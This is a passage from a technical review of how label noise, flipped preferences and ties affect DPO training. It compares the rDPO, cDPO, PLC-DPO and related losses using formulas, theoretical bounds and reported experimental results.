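With no flips, DPO would have a loss of 0.31 and a push of 0.27 on this pair, and rDPO reproduces both on average. rDPO makes a larger update on every label, including the flipped ones, but the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones, so the net push is still in the right direction. Under cDPO the net push is negative because a margin of 1 is already larger than the margin that minimizes the smoothed loss. Training therefore moves the model back toward the reference model, even though it ranks the pair correctly.

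### What rDPO costs near a flip rate of 50%

The rDPO loss is right on average, but a single value can be far off. In the example, it is −0.02 for four labels in five and 1.65 for the fifth. The standard deviation is m × √(e(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e). For a margin of 1, that is 0.4 at 10% flips, 0.7 at 20%, 1.1 at 30%, 2.4 at 40% and 25 at 49%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero, which is consistent with random labels carrying no information about the true preferences.

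Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by 1 − 2e keeps the variance bounded and doesn't change which model minimizes the loss. But it also shrinks the average difference in loss between a good model and a bad one by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the signal is just as weak relative to the scatter and the problem is no easier.

With high probability, the expected reward of rDPO's model falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of trained parameters, n is the number of pairs, and e is the flip rate. The constant depends on β and on how well the starting model's answers cover the kinds of answers the best model would give. This bound applies to models that train only a final layer on top of fixed features. For a full neural network, the bound on the error in the parameters includes a term that more data does not remove.

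The guarantee also applies to averages over many labels, and rDPO behaves worse on single ones. Because of the reward for margin, its loss on a pair has no lower limit. The weight never drops below e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.33 at 20% flips and 0.75 at 30%. rDPO therefore pushes a network that can fit individual pairs more strongly toward memorizing flipped labels than DPO does. In contrast, cDPO's loss on a single pair is lowest at a finite margin (1.39 at 20% flips), and training pulls the margin back when it exceeds that value.

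### How the corrections performed

Luo and colleagues gave both corrections the true rate of injected flips. This is the best case for the corrections, because nobody knows the rate in a real dataset. The table shows the results after two passes.

| Loss function | Win rate, 10% flips | 20% | 30% | Mean win rate | Mean preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 65.2 |
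| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 64.6 |
| cDPO | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 66.2 |

rDPO won back 3.5 of the 4.1 points lost at 10% flips, 4.9 of 8.3 at 20%, and 5.5 of 15.5 at 30%. That is roughly what the theory would lead one to expect. The correction removes the bias, but the scatter remains and grows with the flip rate. (Two methods that estimate the reliability of each pair separately averaged about 54, above even clean-label DPO.)

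cDPO did worse than no correction at every flip rate, and the arithmetic of smoothing explains why. Flips have already pulled the reported probability toward one half, by a factor of 1 − 2e. Smoothing pulls it by the same factor again. For a clear-cut pair with p = 0.95 and 20% flips, the best margin is 2.94 with clean labels, 1.21 under DPO and 0.67 under cDPO.

cDPO at a flip rate of e effectively has the same target as plain DPO at a flip rate of 2e(1 − e), which turns 10%, 20% and 30% into 18%, 32% and 42%. The measured win rates are close to this prediction. DPO's curve gives about 42.5 at 18% flips, and cDPO scored 43.9 at 10%. DPO should be slightly below 34.5 at 32% flips, and cDPO scored 36.6 at 20%. cDPO's small advantage over the prediction makes sense, because smoothing reproduces the average effect of extra flips without adding their random variation.

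Ranking the losses by held-out accuracy reverses their order by answer quality, with cDPO highest and rDPO lowest. This fits how the two losses treat individual labels, since cDPO limits memorization and rDPO encourages it. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would have picked cDPO, even though training with it produced the worst answers.

After one pass, the three losses performed almost equally, with mean win rates of 30.4 for rDPO, 30.0 for DPO and 29.3 for cDPO. While all margins are near zero, each correction only multiplies every example's weight by the same constant. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides its updates by the typical size of recent gradients, so a constant factor mostly cancels. If Luo and colleagues used Adam or a similar optimizer, the corrections could start to matter only once the margins had spread out.

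The earlier studies rank the two corrections the same way. In the IMDb experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, with 40% flips, the average score after 1,000 steps was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 0.32, as would be expected if about 88% of its reviews scored near 1 and the rest near 0. So the model trained with DPO on flipped labels seems to have written many good reviews and some plainly negative ones. The spread would have been much smaller if all its reviews had become slightly less positive.

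This is an easy test for rDPO because positive tone is a single feature that all pairs share, and the researchers had removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less. Under those conditions, 10,000 pairs are evidently enough even when flips leave only a fifth of the signal.

Wu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from rDPO on Anthropic HH. At 40% flips, preference accuracy was 57.1% for rDPO, 55.3% for cDPO and 55.2% for DPO. Win rates differed more, at 53.5% for rDPO, 45.7% for cDPO and 49.0% for DPO. Smoothing (cDPO) again barely changed accuracy but lowered the win rate.

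### Why smoothing can hurt even with accurate probabilities

A single flip rate for the whole dataset may be too crude, and smoothing might work if each pair had its own probability. Furuta and colleagues tested this by using PaLM 2-L to estimate how likely each answer was to be the better one. They then used that probability, a soft label, in the cDPO loss in place of 1 − e.

With no injected noise, cDPO beat PaLM 2-L's plans on 76.0% of prompts, and DPO, which used only the direction of each label, beat them on 83.2%. When the researchers flipped labels at a rate of 30%, cDPO fell 5.4 points to 70.6%, and DPO fell 3.6 points to 79.6%.

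cDPO fell further behind DPO when there was more smoothing. In a version of the dataset with no soft labels of 0.8 or above, cDPO won on 68.6% of prompts and DPO on 84.8%. On the original pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, where PaLM 2-L was either nearly certain or close to undecided about most pairs, the two were about equal, at 83.7% and 84.8%. cDPO also trailed DPO on Plasma Plan with Google's open models, by 6.6 points on Gemma-2B and 5.2 on Gemma-7B.

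Furuta and colleagues blame a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing answers. cDPO trains the model only until its predicted probability equals the soft label, while DPO has no such stopping point. For a pair with a soft label of 0.7, cDPO stops at a margin of 0.85, even if moving further toward the better answer would improve what the model writes.

A toy problem illustrates the mismatch. It has 100 possible actions, a reward that changes linearly from one action to the next, and training data with two peaks, one in a low-reward region. cDPO fitted the preference probabilities accurately, but the resulting policy still had its highest probability in the low-reward region because so much of the training data was concentrated there. DPO moved enough probability to the high-reward actions to make one of them the most likely. Similarly, a small shift in the right direction may not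 change the output of a language model that always picks the most likely next word.

Their preference accuracies support this reading. cDPO had the best average accuracy across three test sets. DPO scored 94.0% on pairs like those in training but only 61.6% and 66.3% on pairs that included answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Although DPO generated better answers than cDPO, it was less accurate at ranking unfamiliar ones.

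If this explanation is right, smoothing should do less harm when developers use it to train a separate reward model, because the model's scores would shrink but mostly stay in order, and reinforcement learning could still use them. The one available test is consistent with this. Chowdhury and colleagues also ran the older two-stage method on IMDb with 40% of labels flipped, and the average score rose from 0.78 without a correction to 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO-style loss.

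Furuta and colleagues propose a different use of soft labels. Their loss multiplies the margin by 2p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the soft label, so pairs near a tie have almost no influence and pairs with confident labels have nearly full influence. The method won on 85.5% of prompts with no flips and 81.1% with 30% of labels flipped. It beat DPO at both flip rates, but its win rate fell at least as much, so it seems to make better use of the labels overall without making the model more tolerant of flips.

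### Corrections on unflipped data

A correction can cost something when there is little to correct. Wu and colleagues ran each loss on Anthropic HH without injecting any flips. The win rate was 54.4% for DPO, 52.2% for rDPO and 51.5% for cDPO. Chowdhury and colleagues found the opposite for rDPO on the same dataset, also without injected flips. Assuming a flip rate of 10%, they measured how much each loss improved the win rate over the starting model:

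| Model | DPO | rDPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 22.2% | 24.3% | 18.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

In both studies, smoothing lowered scores by a few points, but rDPO scored higher than DPO in one and lower in the other. The original labels contain natural errors, so a modest correction could well help, but the differences between rDPO and DPO are small enough to be due to chance or tuning. Chowdhury and colleagues chose a rate of 10% because it gave the best preference accuracy of the four they tried, but later results from Luo and colleagues suggest that preference accuracy does not reliably predict answer quality.

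Assuming too high a flip rate can make rDPO push margins up without limit. If labels favor the better answer with probability q and the developer assumes a flip rate of e, rDPO's target probability is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). If there are no flips but the developer assumes 20%, a pair with q = 0.7 has a target of 0.83, which nearly doubles its best margin, from 0.85 to 1.61. A pair with q = 0.95 has a target of 1.25, and because no probability can exceed 1, the loss keeps pushing the margin up. Assuming too low a rate is safer because it only leaves part of the shrinkage uncorrected.

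Several groups have therefore looked for losses that don't need the flip rate. Dr. DPO, from Wu and colleagues, gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. At its default setting, it multiplies a pair's usual DPO weight, σ(−m), by a factor proportional to σ(m), where m is the margin. A flipped label at a margin of −3 then has the same weight as a correct label at +3, instead of about twenty times as much.

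Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate, from 66.2% with no flips to 58.8% at 40%, so on this dataset it did not appear to reduce accuracy when the labels were unflipped. Its accuracy still fell by 7.4 points, almost as much as DPO's 8.4. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no flips to 61.7% when the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. It is hard to see why wrong labels would improve the answers, and rDPO's win rate also rose slightly. Win rates in this experiment probably vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the flips, which is another reason not to make much of the two-point gap between DPO and rDPO on unflipped data.

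In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combine a loss of this kind with filtering. When the model strongly contradicts a label, their loss reduces the pair's weight, whereas DPO would increase it. They alternate between training and discarding the pairs with the highest losses. They report that the win rate on Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B dropped by at most 4% with 40% artificial noise.

They designed a new loss partly because the DPO loss detects flipped labels poorly. They work out how close the model must be to its final state to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher DPO loss than a correctly labelled one. At a flip rate of 30%, if the better answer wins with probability 0.6 in both pairs, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. By the same formula, the limit is 18 points if the better answer wins with probability 0.95. The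 model can therefore pick out flipped labels on clear-cut pairs much earlier in training than on close ones.

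## How separation between good and bad answers affects tolerance to noise

The same flip rate harms training far more on some datasets than on others. Im and Li (2025) offer a theoretical explanation in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They bound the share of new pairs that a model ranks wrongly after training on noisy labels. The bound depends on the flip rate, the number of training pairs and the separation of the data.

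Separation here means the distance between prompts that call for one answer and prompts that call for another, not how much better one answer is than the other.

### Yes-or-no questions as a model of preference data

The theory allows only two answers, each one token (a word or part of a word) long. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) gives Anthropic's persona dataset as an example of such data. For each of many traits, such as risk aversion, the dataset has 500 statements that fit the trait and 500 that contradict it. The prompt asks the model whether it would say the statement. "Yes" is the better answer for statements that fit the trait, and "No" for those that contradict it.

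Before choosing a token, a language model turns the prompt into an embedding, a vector of d numbers. Im and Li assume every embedding has length one. The "Yes" prompts cluster around one direction and the "No" prompts around another, and the angle between these directions is 2φ. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for directions. The concentration γ describes how tightly the cluster gathers and is unrelated to the temperature γ in the T5 experiments.

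When d is large, an embedding's average component along its cluster's direction is about t = (√(1 + γ²) − 1)/γ. This gives t ≈ 0.06 at γ = 1/8, 0.24 at γ = 1/2 and 0.62 at γ = 2. Half the distance between the cluster means is then h = t × sin φ, a convenient single measure of separation.

Im and Li study two kinds of noise. The first flips labels at random at rate e. The second keeps the correct label with probability σ(gap/ω), like the stochastic source of Gao and colleagues with ω as the temperature. Here the gap depends on how clearly a prompt belongs to its cluster, so most flips occur on borderline prompts.

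The results apply to losses of the form f(m), where m is the margin. DPO uses −log σ(m). Among its alternatives, IPO uses (m − 1/2)² and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m).

### The theorem

Suppose that the number of pairs N is at least 25, that d is at least 64, and that the flip rate satisfies

e ≤ 1/2 − A × (2 + γ)/γ × √(log N / N)

Then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the error on new pairs is at most

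c × exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

The error is the share of new pairs on which the margin has the wrong sign or is zero, and c is an unspecified constant. The factor A depends on the angle and on a number δ that limits the length of training:

A = 3/2 + 16 / ( γ/(5(2 + γ)) − cos φ − 2√δ )²

The expression in the large brackets has to be positive, and tan φ can't exceed √(log N).

As long as the flip rate stays below the threshold, the bound on the error is the same at 5% flips as at 30%. The threshold approaches 50% as the number of pairs grows, and it is higher for tighter clusters. For loose clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), ignoring logarithms, where γ is the concentration and e is the flip rate. The data requirement for rDPO also includes the factor (1 − 2e)², but not γ². Because of the γ² factor, halving the concentration quadruples the data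 needed to tolerate the same flip rate.

### Why the theorem holds

At the start of training, all of these losses weight every pair equally. The first step moves the model along the difference between the average embeddings of prompts labelled "Yes" and prompts labelled "No". Random flips shrink this difference to a fraction 1 − 2e of its true length without changing its direction, while the scatter in the averages stays around 1/√N. The learned direction is therefore accurate if (1 − 2e) × h is large compared with 1/√N.

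Im and Li then bound how fast the weights can change, and conclude that the direction hardly turns if training is short enough. Finally, they show that almost every new prompt from a tight cluster lies on the correct side of the ideal boundary and well away from it, so a somewhat tilted boundary still classifies it correctly. The share of exceptions falls exponentially with d, which gives the bound on the error.

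One step in Im and Li's proof is wrong. To limit the scatter perpendicular to a cluster's direction, they bound the length of the average perpendicular component by 4/N. But the average of N/2 independent random directions has a length of about √(2/N). For 2,000 pairs, that is 0.03, while their bound is 0.002. Correcting the proof would change the constants, but the dependence on flip rate and sample size would probably stay the same, because the argument already allows for scatter of order √(log N / N) elsewhere.

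### A worked example

The lemma about the learned direction has a simpler condition than the full theorem, with A = 3/2. For N = 2,000 pairs, √(log N / N) is 0.062. The highest permitted flip rate is then 0.5 − 1.5 × 2 × 0.062, or 31%, for the tight clusters (γ = 2), and 0.5 − 1.5 × 5 × 0.062, or 4%, for the loose ones (γ = 1/2). At 20% flips, only the tight clusters satisfy the condition. The loose clusters would need about 5,400 pairs to satisfy it, and the tight ones about 650.

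Data that fall outside a guarantee may still be perfectly learnable, so it helps to estimate the accuracy directly. The spread of each cluster in any one direction is about s = √((1 − t²)/d), and a typical prompt lies h/s standard deviations from the ideal boundary. Estimating the boundary from noisy labels reduces that distance, which gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( (h/s) / √(1 + 1/(N(1 − 2e)²h²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this estimate with d = 512 and φ = 60°, values that Im and Li use in their simulations.

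| Concentration γ | No flips, 2,000 pairs | 20% flips, 2,000 pairs | 40% flips, 2,000 pairs | 40% flips, 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 87% | 84% | 70% | 85% |
| 1/4 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 1/2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When 40% of the preference labels are flipped, DPO shows no measurable drop in performance on the data where good and bad answers are best separated, but it drops 17 points where they are least separated. Training on ten times as many pairs recovers nearly all of those 17 points.

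The estimate also shows that the lemma is conservative. At γ = 1/2, the lemma's condition fails when more than 4% of labels are flipped, but the model should still rank almost every new pair correctly when 40% are flipped.

### The experiments

Im and Li first trained a linear model with two outputs on simulated embeddings, for ten passes through the data. They varied γ from 1/8 to 2 with 2,000 pairs, then held γ at 1/2 and compared 200, 600 and 2,000 pairs. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 2.5 percentage points and averaged 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed close to perfect over a wide range of flip rates when the clusters were tight, and fell sooner when the clusters were loose or there were fewer pairs. The results were similar for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

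They then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two behaviors from Anthropic's persona data. They avoided Anthropic HH because its original labels already contain an estimated 25 to 30% noise. The less separated behavior was "desire to remove safety precautions", and the more separated one was "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate). For each, they used 90% of the statements for training and 10% for testing, set β = 0.1, raised the flip rate in steps of five percentage points and averaged ten runs.

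Their settings for the second kind of noise show roughly how much the two behaviors differ. They fitted a linear classifier to the embeddings, treated its scores as the true rewards, and searched for the ω that would flip a given share of labels. Flipping 20% of labels required an ω of 3.7 for the first behavior and 20.3 for the second, so the reward gaps were roughly five times as wide for the second.

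Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the more separated behavior than on the less separated one, where it declined steadily. Im and Li plot these results without tabulating them, so only the shape of the curves can be compared with the theory. The comparison also covers only two behaviors, which may differ in ways other than separation. Each behavior has about 1,000 statements, of which only about 100 are in the test set.

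### How far the theorem's conditions are from practice

None of these experiments meets the conditions of the full theorem. The fraction γ/(5(2 + γ)) is always below 0.2, so cos φ must also be below 0.2, which puts the cluster directions at least 157° apart. That makes tan²φ greater than 24. Since tan φ can't exceed √(log N), the dataset needs more than e²⁴ pairs, or about 26 billion. At γ = 2, the value for the tightest clusters in the simulations, the dataset would need about 10⁴³ pairs.

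The simulations use φ = 60° for random flips, where cos φ is 0.5, and φ = 90° for the second kind of noise, where tan φ is infinite. So the experiments can support the general picture, but they don't test the bound.

Real embeddings only partly fit the assumed distribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, their lengths vary by less than 1%, as the theory requires. Their average cosine similarity to the mean of their own group is 0.956, which Im and Li take as a sign of tight clusters. But they had found in 2024 that the embeddings of statements about quite different traits share a large common component in Llama 2 7B. The high similarity could come mostly from such a component, in which case the "Yes" and "No" groups would point in nearly the same direction.

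The limit on training time is just as severe. The theorem requires 2√δ to be below 0.2, so δ must be below 0.01. For DPO, this keeps every margin below about 0.01, while the best margin for a clear-cut pair with clean labels is around 3. A model that has moved so little may already rank new pairs correctly, but it would write almost the same answers as the reference model. The theorem also doesn't cover later training, when flipped pairs gain extra weight and a network can memorize them.

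### Whether the theory predicts accelerating losses

A second part of the theorem states that at a flip rate of 50%, the expected error is one half and the curve of error against flip rate has zero curvature. This follows from symmetry for any degree of separation, because reversing every label produces a mirror-image model, so the errors at flip rates e and 1 − e add up to one. This result doesn't imply that error rises faster and faster as the flip rate increases, since an error that always equalled the flip rate would meet both conditions while rising in a straight line.

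When the error stays near zero over a wide range of flip rates, it must then rise steeply to reach one half at 50%. This is why accuracy falls faster as the flip rate increases. In the worked example with γ = 1/8, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points as the flip rate rises from 0% to 20%, by 14 from 20% to 40%, and by 20 from 40% to 50%.

Preference accuracy on Anthropic HH has a similar shape. In *Learning Where It Matters*, DPO on Pythia-2.8B scored 63.3% with no injected flips, 62.9% at 20% and 57.0% at 40%. If its lead over chance had shrunk in proportion to 1 − 2e, the last two figures would have been 58.0% and 52.7%. (The score at 10% was slightly below the one at 20%, so chance differences of about half a point are to be expected.)

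The theory is less informative about win rates, because a ranking error near zero does not determine how much the answers improve. It is consistent both with the losses that Gao and colleagues measured on T5 models, which steepened as noise increased, and with the drop that Luo and colleagues found from the first 10% of flips onward. The first step of the proof suggests one reason for an early drop, which is that flips make the model's first update smaller even when its direction stays correct.

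### What changes with long answers

In the yes-or-no setting, the effect of one training pair on another is the product of two fixed numbers. One measures whether the pairs have the same answers, and the other how similar their prompts are. A correct label can cancel a flipped one because thousands of pairs all compare "Yes" with "No". The theory predicts that pairs with no answer tokens in common have no effect on each other.

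Free-form answers rarely repeat, so correct labels can cancel flipped ones only through features that different answers share. Im and Li (2024) derived the equations for longer answers, where the effect of one pair on another depends partly on the model's current token probabilities, which change during training. They called a strong guarantee for this case "highly non-trivial" and did not give one. The experiments on Llama-3.1-8B limited answers to six tokens, so they don't provide evidence about long answers either.

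For free-form text, separation would more naturally mean how much the two answers in a pair differ. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes DPO for a model that trains only a linear layer on fixed features. Flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, at every point in training. A pair with very different answers therefore helps training more when its label is right and harms it more when its label is wrong. The difference in features may not reflect a difference in quality, because two equally good answers can differ greatly in length or style.

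Making the rejected answers worse widens the gap between them and the chosen answers, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that this has limited benefit once the two are different enough, and that the quality of the chosen answers matters more.

Im and Li suggest that developers check how concentrated and separated their data are before training, and switch to a noise-aware loss if the separation is poor. This check is difficult because measuring the distance between the groups requires labels. With 30% random flips, the measured distance between the group means is only 40% of the true distance, so a developer who doesn't know the flip rate can't tell noisy labels from poorly separated data.

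The theory's other remedy is to collect more pairs, which works if there is a correct label to recover. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that much of the noise in human preferences comes from subjectivity and inconsistency, which more data won't remove.

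## Tied pairs and pairs with small score gaps

Reversing a flipped label corrects it, but a tied pair has no correct label. In August 2026, Cho and colleagues tested the two problems separately by injecting exact ties into one dataset and flipped labels into others. Other groups have trained models on pairs whose answers naturally have similar scores, and their results differ on how harmful these pairs are.

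### How much signal ties and flips remove

Suppose tied pairs with random labels replace a share t of the clear-cut pairs in a dataset. The ties' effects on the model cancel on average, which leaves 1 − t of the signal, compared with 1 − 2e for random flips at rate e. Flipping 30% of pairs therefore leaves 0.4 of the signal, while replacing 30% with ties leaves 0.7, the same as flipping 15%.

Under the inverse-square rule for data, 30% ties require 2.0 times the usual number of pairs, while 30% flips require 6.3 times. A developer who could find and delete the ties would need only 1.4 times the usual number, since the remaining 70% of pairs would all be informative. Deleting flipped pairs would also reduce the factor to 1.4, and reversing them would reduce it to 1. Finding flips therefore saves much more data than finding ties.

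### How PLC-DPO handles each pair

PLC-DPO, the method that Cho and colleagues propose, tries to find both during training. It uses no information beyond the dataset and the model's own margins. For each batch of pairs, it takes four steps:

1. It standardizes each margin m by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their running standard deviation. The result is z.
2. It computes three scores. The clean score rises by z/0.55, the flip score falls by z/0.55, and the tie score falls by |z|/1.15, each from its own starting value. It then converts the scores into three positive weights that add up to one.
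3. It computes three losses. The clean loss is the DPO loss L(m), the flip loss is L(−m), and the tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero.
4. It averages the three losses using the weights and blends the result with the ordinary DPO loss. The corrected loss gets a larger share of the blend when one of the three weights is dominant, up to a maximum of 85%.

During the first 7% of training, only the ordinary DPO loss applies, because the margins start at zero and provide no information about the labels yet. The correction then builds up slowly. In one run, it averaged 29% of the loss, but only 1.9% of the total correction occurred in the first fifth of training.

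The weights depend strongly on the margin. At these default settings, increasing the margin by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that a pair is clean rather than flipped by about 38. An increase from the average margin to one standard deviation above it also divides the odds that a pair is tied rather than clean by about 15.

The correction is in effect label smoothing with a separate target for each pair. For a pair with a flip weight of 1, the ordinary loss still makes up 15% of the blend, so the total loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.15/0.85), or −1.73. At a margin of −3, training pushes the model toward the label with a strength of 0.10, compared with 0.95 under DPO. At a margin of zero, it pushes the model away from the label with a strength of 0.35.

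Subtracting the average margin is a weakness of PLC-DPO. Once most margins are positive, a pair with a margin of exactly zero is below average, and PLC-DPO treats that as evidence of a flipped label. The tie weight is largest relative to the other weights for pairs with an average margin, which may not be the pairs whose two responses the model scores equally.

PLC-DPO has to infer ties because the datasets record only a chosen and a rejected answer. If annotators could report ties, the loss could use them directly. In the Rao-Kupper model, a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer wins with probability σ(gap − α), the second with probability σ(−gap − α), and they tie with the remaining probability. The parameter α sets how large a gap has to be before annotators notice it. Fitting this model to a reported tie pulls the margin toward zero, with a pull that weakens as the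 margin shrinks. The tie loss in PLC-DPO instead pulls with a strength of at least 0.5 at any nonzero margin.

### Injected ties and injected flips

For the tie test, Cho and colleagues replaced 5 to 30% of the UltraFeedback training pairs with pairs whose two answers had equal scores, and chose the order of the answers at random. They trained PLC-DPO and DPO from scratch on each version of the dataset. They then used a reward model to compare the two models' answers on AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), UltraFeedback (2,000) and Vicuna (80), and averaged the three win rates.

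A similar comparison with flipped labels used Qwen2.5-7B and two other preference datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. The table gives PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data.

| Share of pairs changed | Ties, UltraFeedback | Flips, Nectar-60k | Flips, ORPO-mix-40k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.3 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| 5% | 60.7 | – | – |
| 10% | 59.7 | – | – |
| 20% | 64.4 | 56.5 | 60.5 |
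| 30% | 68.5 | 72.3 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO's lead over an even 50% grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as ties rose to 30%. With 30% flips, the lead grew from almost zero to 22.3 and 19.5 points. Cho and colleagues describe the rise with ties as consistent, although the lead dipped at 10% ties.

The dip is probably due to chance. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on unmodified UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO averages 65.7% on the same three test sets in the paper's main results but 58.3% in a later set of runs with the default settings. Unless the paper leaves out some difference in settings, repeated runs can differ by several points. Vicuna has only 80 prompts but makes up a third of the average, and PLC-DPO's win rate on it had a standard deviation of 7 points across three seeds.

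These leads measure DPO's own decline only indirectly, because each row compares DPO with a different PLC-DPO model. But it is reasonable to assume that corrupting the data did not make PLC-DPO better, in which case DPO must have declined by at least as much as the lead grew. Converting the win rates to log-odds, as before, then implies that DPO trained with 30% ties would beat DPO trained on the unmodified data on at most 39% of prompts. With 30% flips, the limit is 28% on Nectar-60k and 31% on ORPO-mix-40k.

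A 30% share of ties appears to do real damage, though less than a 30% share of flips. In log-odds, the lead grew about half as much with ties as with flips, which matches their signal losses of 0.3 and 0.6. This may be a coincidence, since the datasets differ and the same calculation at 20% gives limits of 44% for ties and 43% and 40% for flips.

A test of the warm-up period may provide a fairer comparison. With 20% of labels flipped, apparently also on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO had a win rate of 71.0% against DPO trained on the same data, compared with 64.4% with 20% ties. This again suggests that flips do more harm than ties, though the 6.6-point difference is not much larger than the variation between runs.

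The size of PLC-DPO's lead over DPO also depends on the judge. With unmodified training data, PLC-DPO's answers beat DPO's on 61.4% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 76.9% of Vicuna prompts when the reward model was the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, they won on 56.8% of a 200-prompt sample of AlpacaEval 2 and 61.3% of Vicuna prompts. The leads in the tie test would probably also be smaller with a different judge.

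Cho and colleagues include a method they call rDPO in their flip comparison. With 30% of labels flipped, its win rate against plain DPO was 48.1% on Nectar-60k and 41.5% on ORPO-mix-40k. These scores shouldn't count as evidence about the noise correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, because this rDPO may be a length penalty with the same abbreviation. The paper cites work on separating length from quality for "rDPO", and its appendix doesn't list the method's settings. The scores would also be surprising for the noise correction, which beat plain DPO in experiments by Luo and colleagues.

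### Whether the tie weight finds ties

PLC-DPO might outperform DPO on data with many ties even if it doesn't detect the ties. To check whether it detects them, Cho and colleagues took a model trained with PLC-DPO on unmodified UltraFeedback and computed its weights on a dataset with 30% injected ties. The table shows the average weights.

| Weight | 3,567 injected ties | 8,445 unmodified pairs |
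|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.711 | 0.789 |
| Flip | 0.194 | 0.127 |
| Tie | 0.094 | 0.084 |

The tie weight barely changes, and the flip weight rises more. A randomly selected tie has a higher tie weight than a randomly selected unmodified pair 62% of the time, and a higher flip weight 66% of the time. The flip weight therefore detects ties better, as expected if subtracting the average margin makes ties look slightly flipped.

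This may not matter much for training. Equal weights on the clean and flip losses also pull the margin toward zero, so the method can neutralize a tie without using the tie loss. In the run with 5% ties, Cho and colleagues report that the difference between the clean and flip weights on the injected pairs shrank by a factor of 4.5. If the tie weight stayed near 0.09, most of that reduction came from the clean and flip weights moving closer together.

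Their ablation, which removed one part of the method at a time, fits this reading. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with unmodified data, removing the tie option lowered the average win rate by 1.4 points, and removing the flip option lowered it by 7.4 points. Nobody has repeated the ablation on data with injected ties, where the tie option should matter most.

The closest comparison is RE-PO, which weighs each label against its reverse but has no tie option. Its win rate against DPO rose from 46.8% without injected ties to 51.6% at 30% ties, while PLC-DPO's rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. PLC-DPO's larger gain gives some support to including a tie option, but the two methods differ in other ways, and PLC-DPO was already well ahead without injected ties.

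Cho and colleagues also checked the same trained model's tie weights against human disagreement by comparing them with annotators' verdicts on 10,461 MultiPref pairs that the model had not been trained on.

| Annotators' verdicts | Pairs | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divergent | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Mostly "tie" | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The order is right and, with this many pairs, very unlikely to be due to chance. But the whole range is 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for the pairs that annotators most often called ties, PLC-DPO puts nine-tenths of the weight on one answer being better. A difference this small can hardly affect training, and a developer could not use it to identify the pairs people disagree on.

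Flips are easier to find, at least when they are random. With 20% random flips, the average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. Cho and colleagues also flipped labels on "hard" pairs, without explaining how they selected them. With 5% of labels flipped this way, the average flip weight was 0.07 on the flipped pairs and 0.28 on the others, so the method gave less weight to a flip where the label was actually wrong. The flipped pairs had the higher weight only at the highest rate tested, 30%. One possible reason is that the model tends to rank hard pairs against their original labels, so flipping a label makes it match the model's ranking.

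*CompassDPO* (2026) also relies on the margin. Its first version, from March 2026, was called wDPO and treated flipped labels and ambiguous comparisons as separate kinds of noise. The current version instead separates two effects on training. It weakens updates that conflict with the preferences the model has learned so far, and it softly caps the influence of pairs with a very high loss. This aim is more modest than diagnosing each pair, and probably more realistic, because a small margin can mean that the answers are equally good or that the model can't yet tell them apart. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF with four models, CompassDPO did better than DPO, especially with injected flips.

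### Pairs with naturally small gaps

Exact ties are rare in training data because developers usually discard them, but close pairs are common. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a score gap below 1 on its ten-point scale. They divided the dataset into three groups by score gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each sample. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap narrowed.

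They also trained two models on 2,000 pairs with equal scores, one on pairs of good answers and the other on pairs of poor ones. GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Because the opponent stays the same, this test shows the effect of ties on DPO more directly than PLC-DPO's leads do. Each cell gives the win rate, followed by the win rate adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model | Before DPO | DPO on ties, good answers | DPO on ties, poor answers | DPO on all of UltraFeedback |
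|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.2 / 3.7 | 6.3 / 2.7 | 7.6 / 2.9 | 16.8 / 9.4 |
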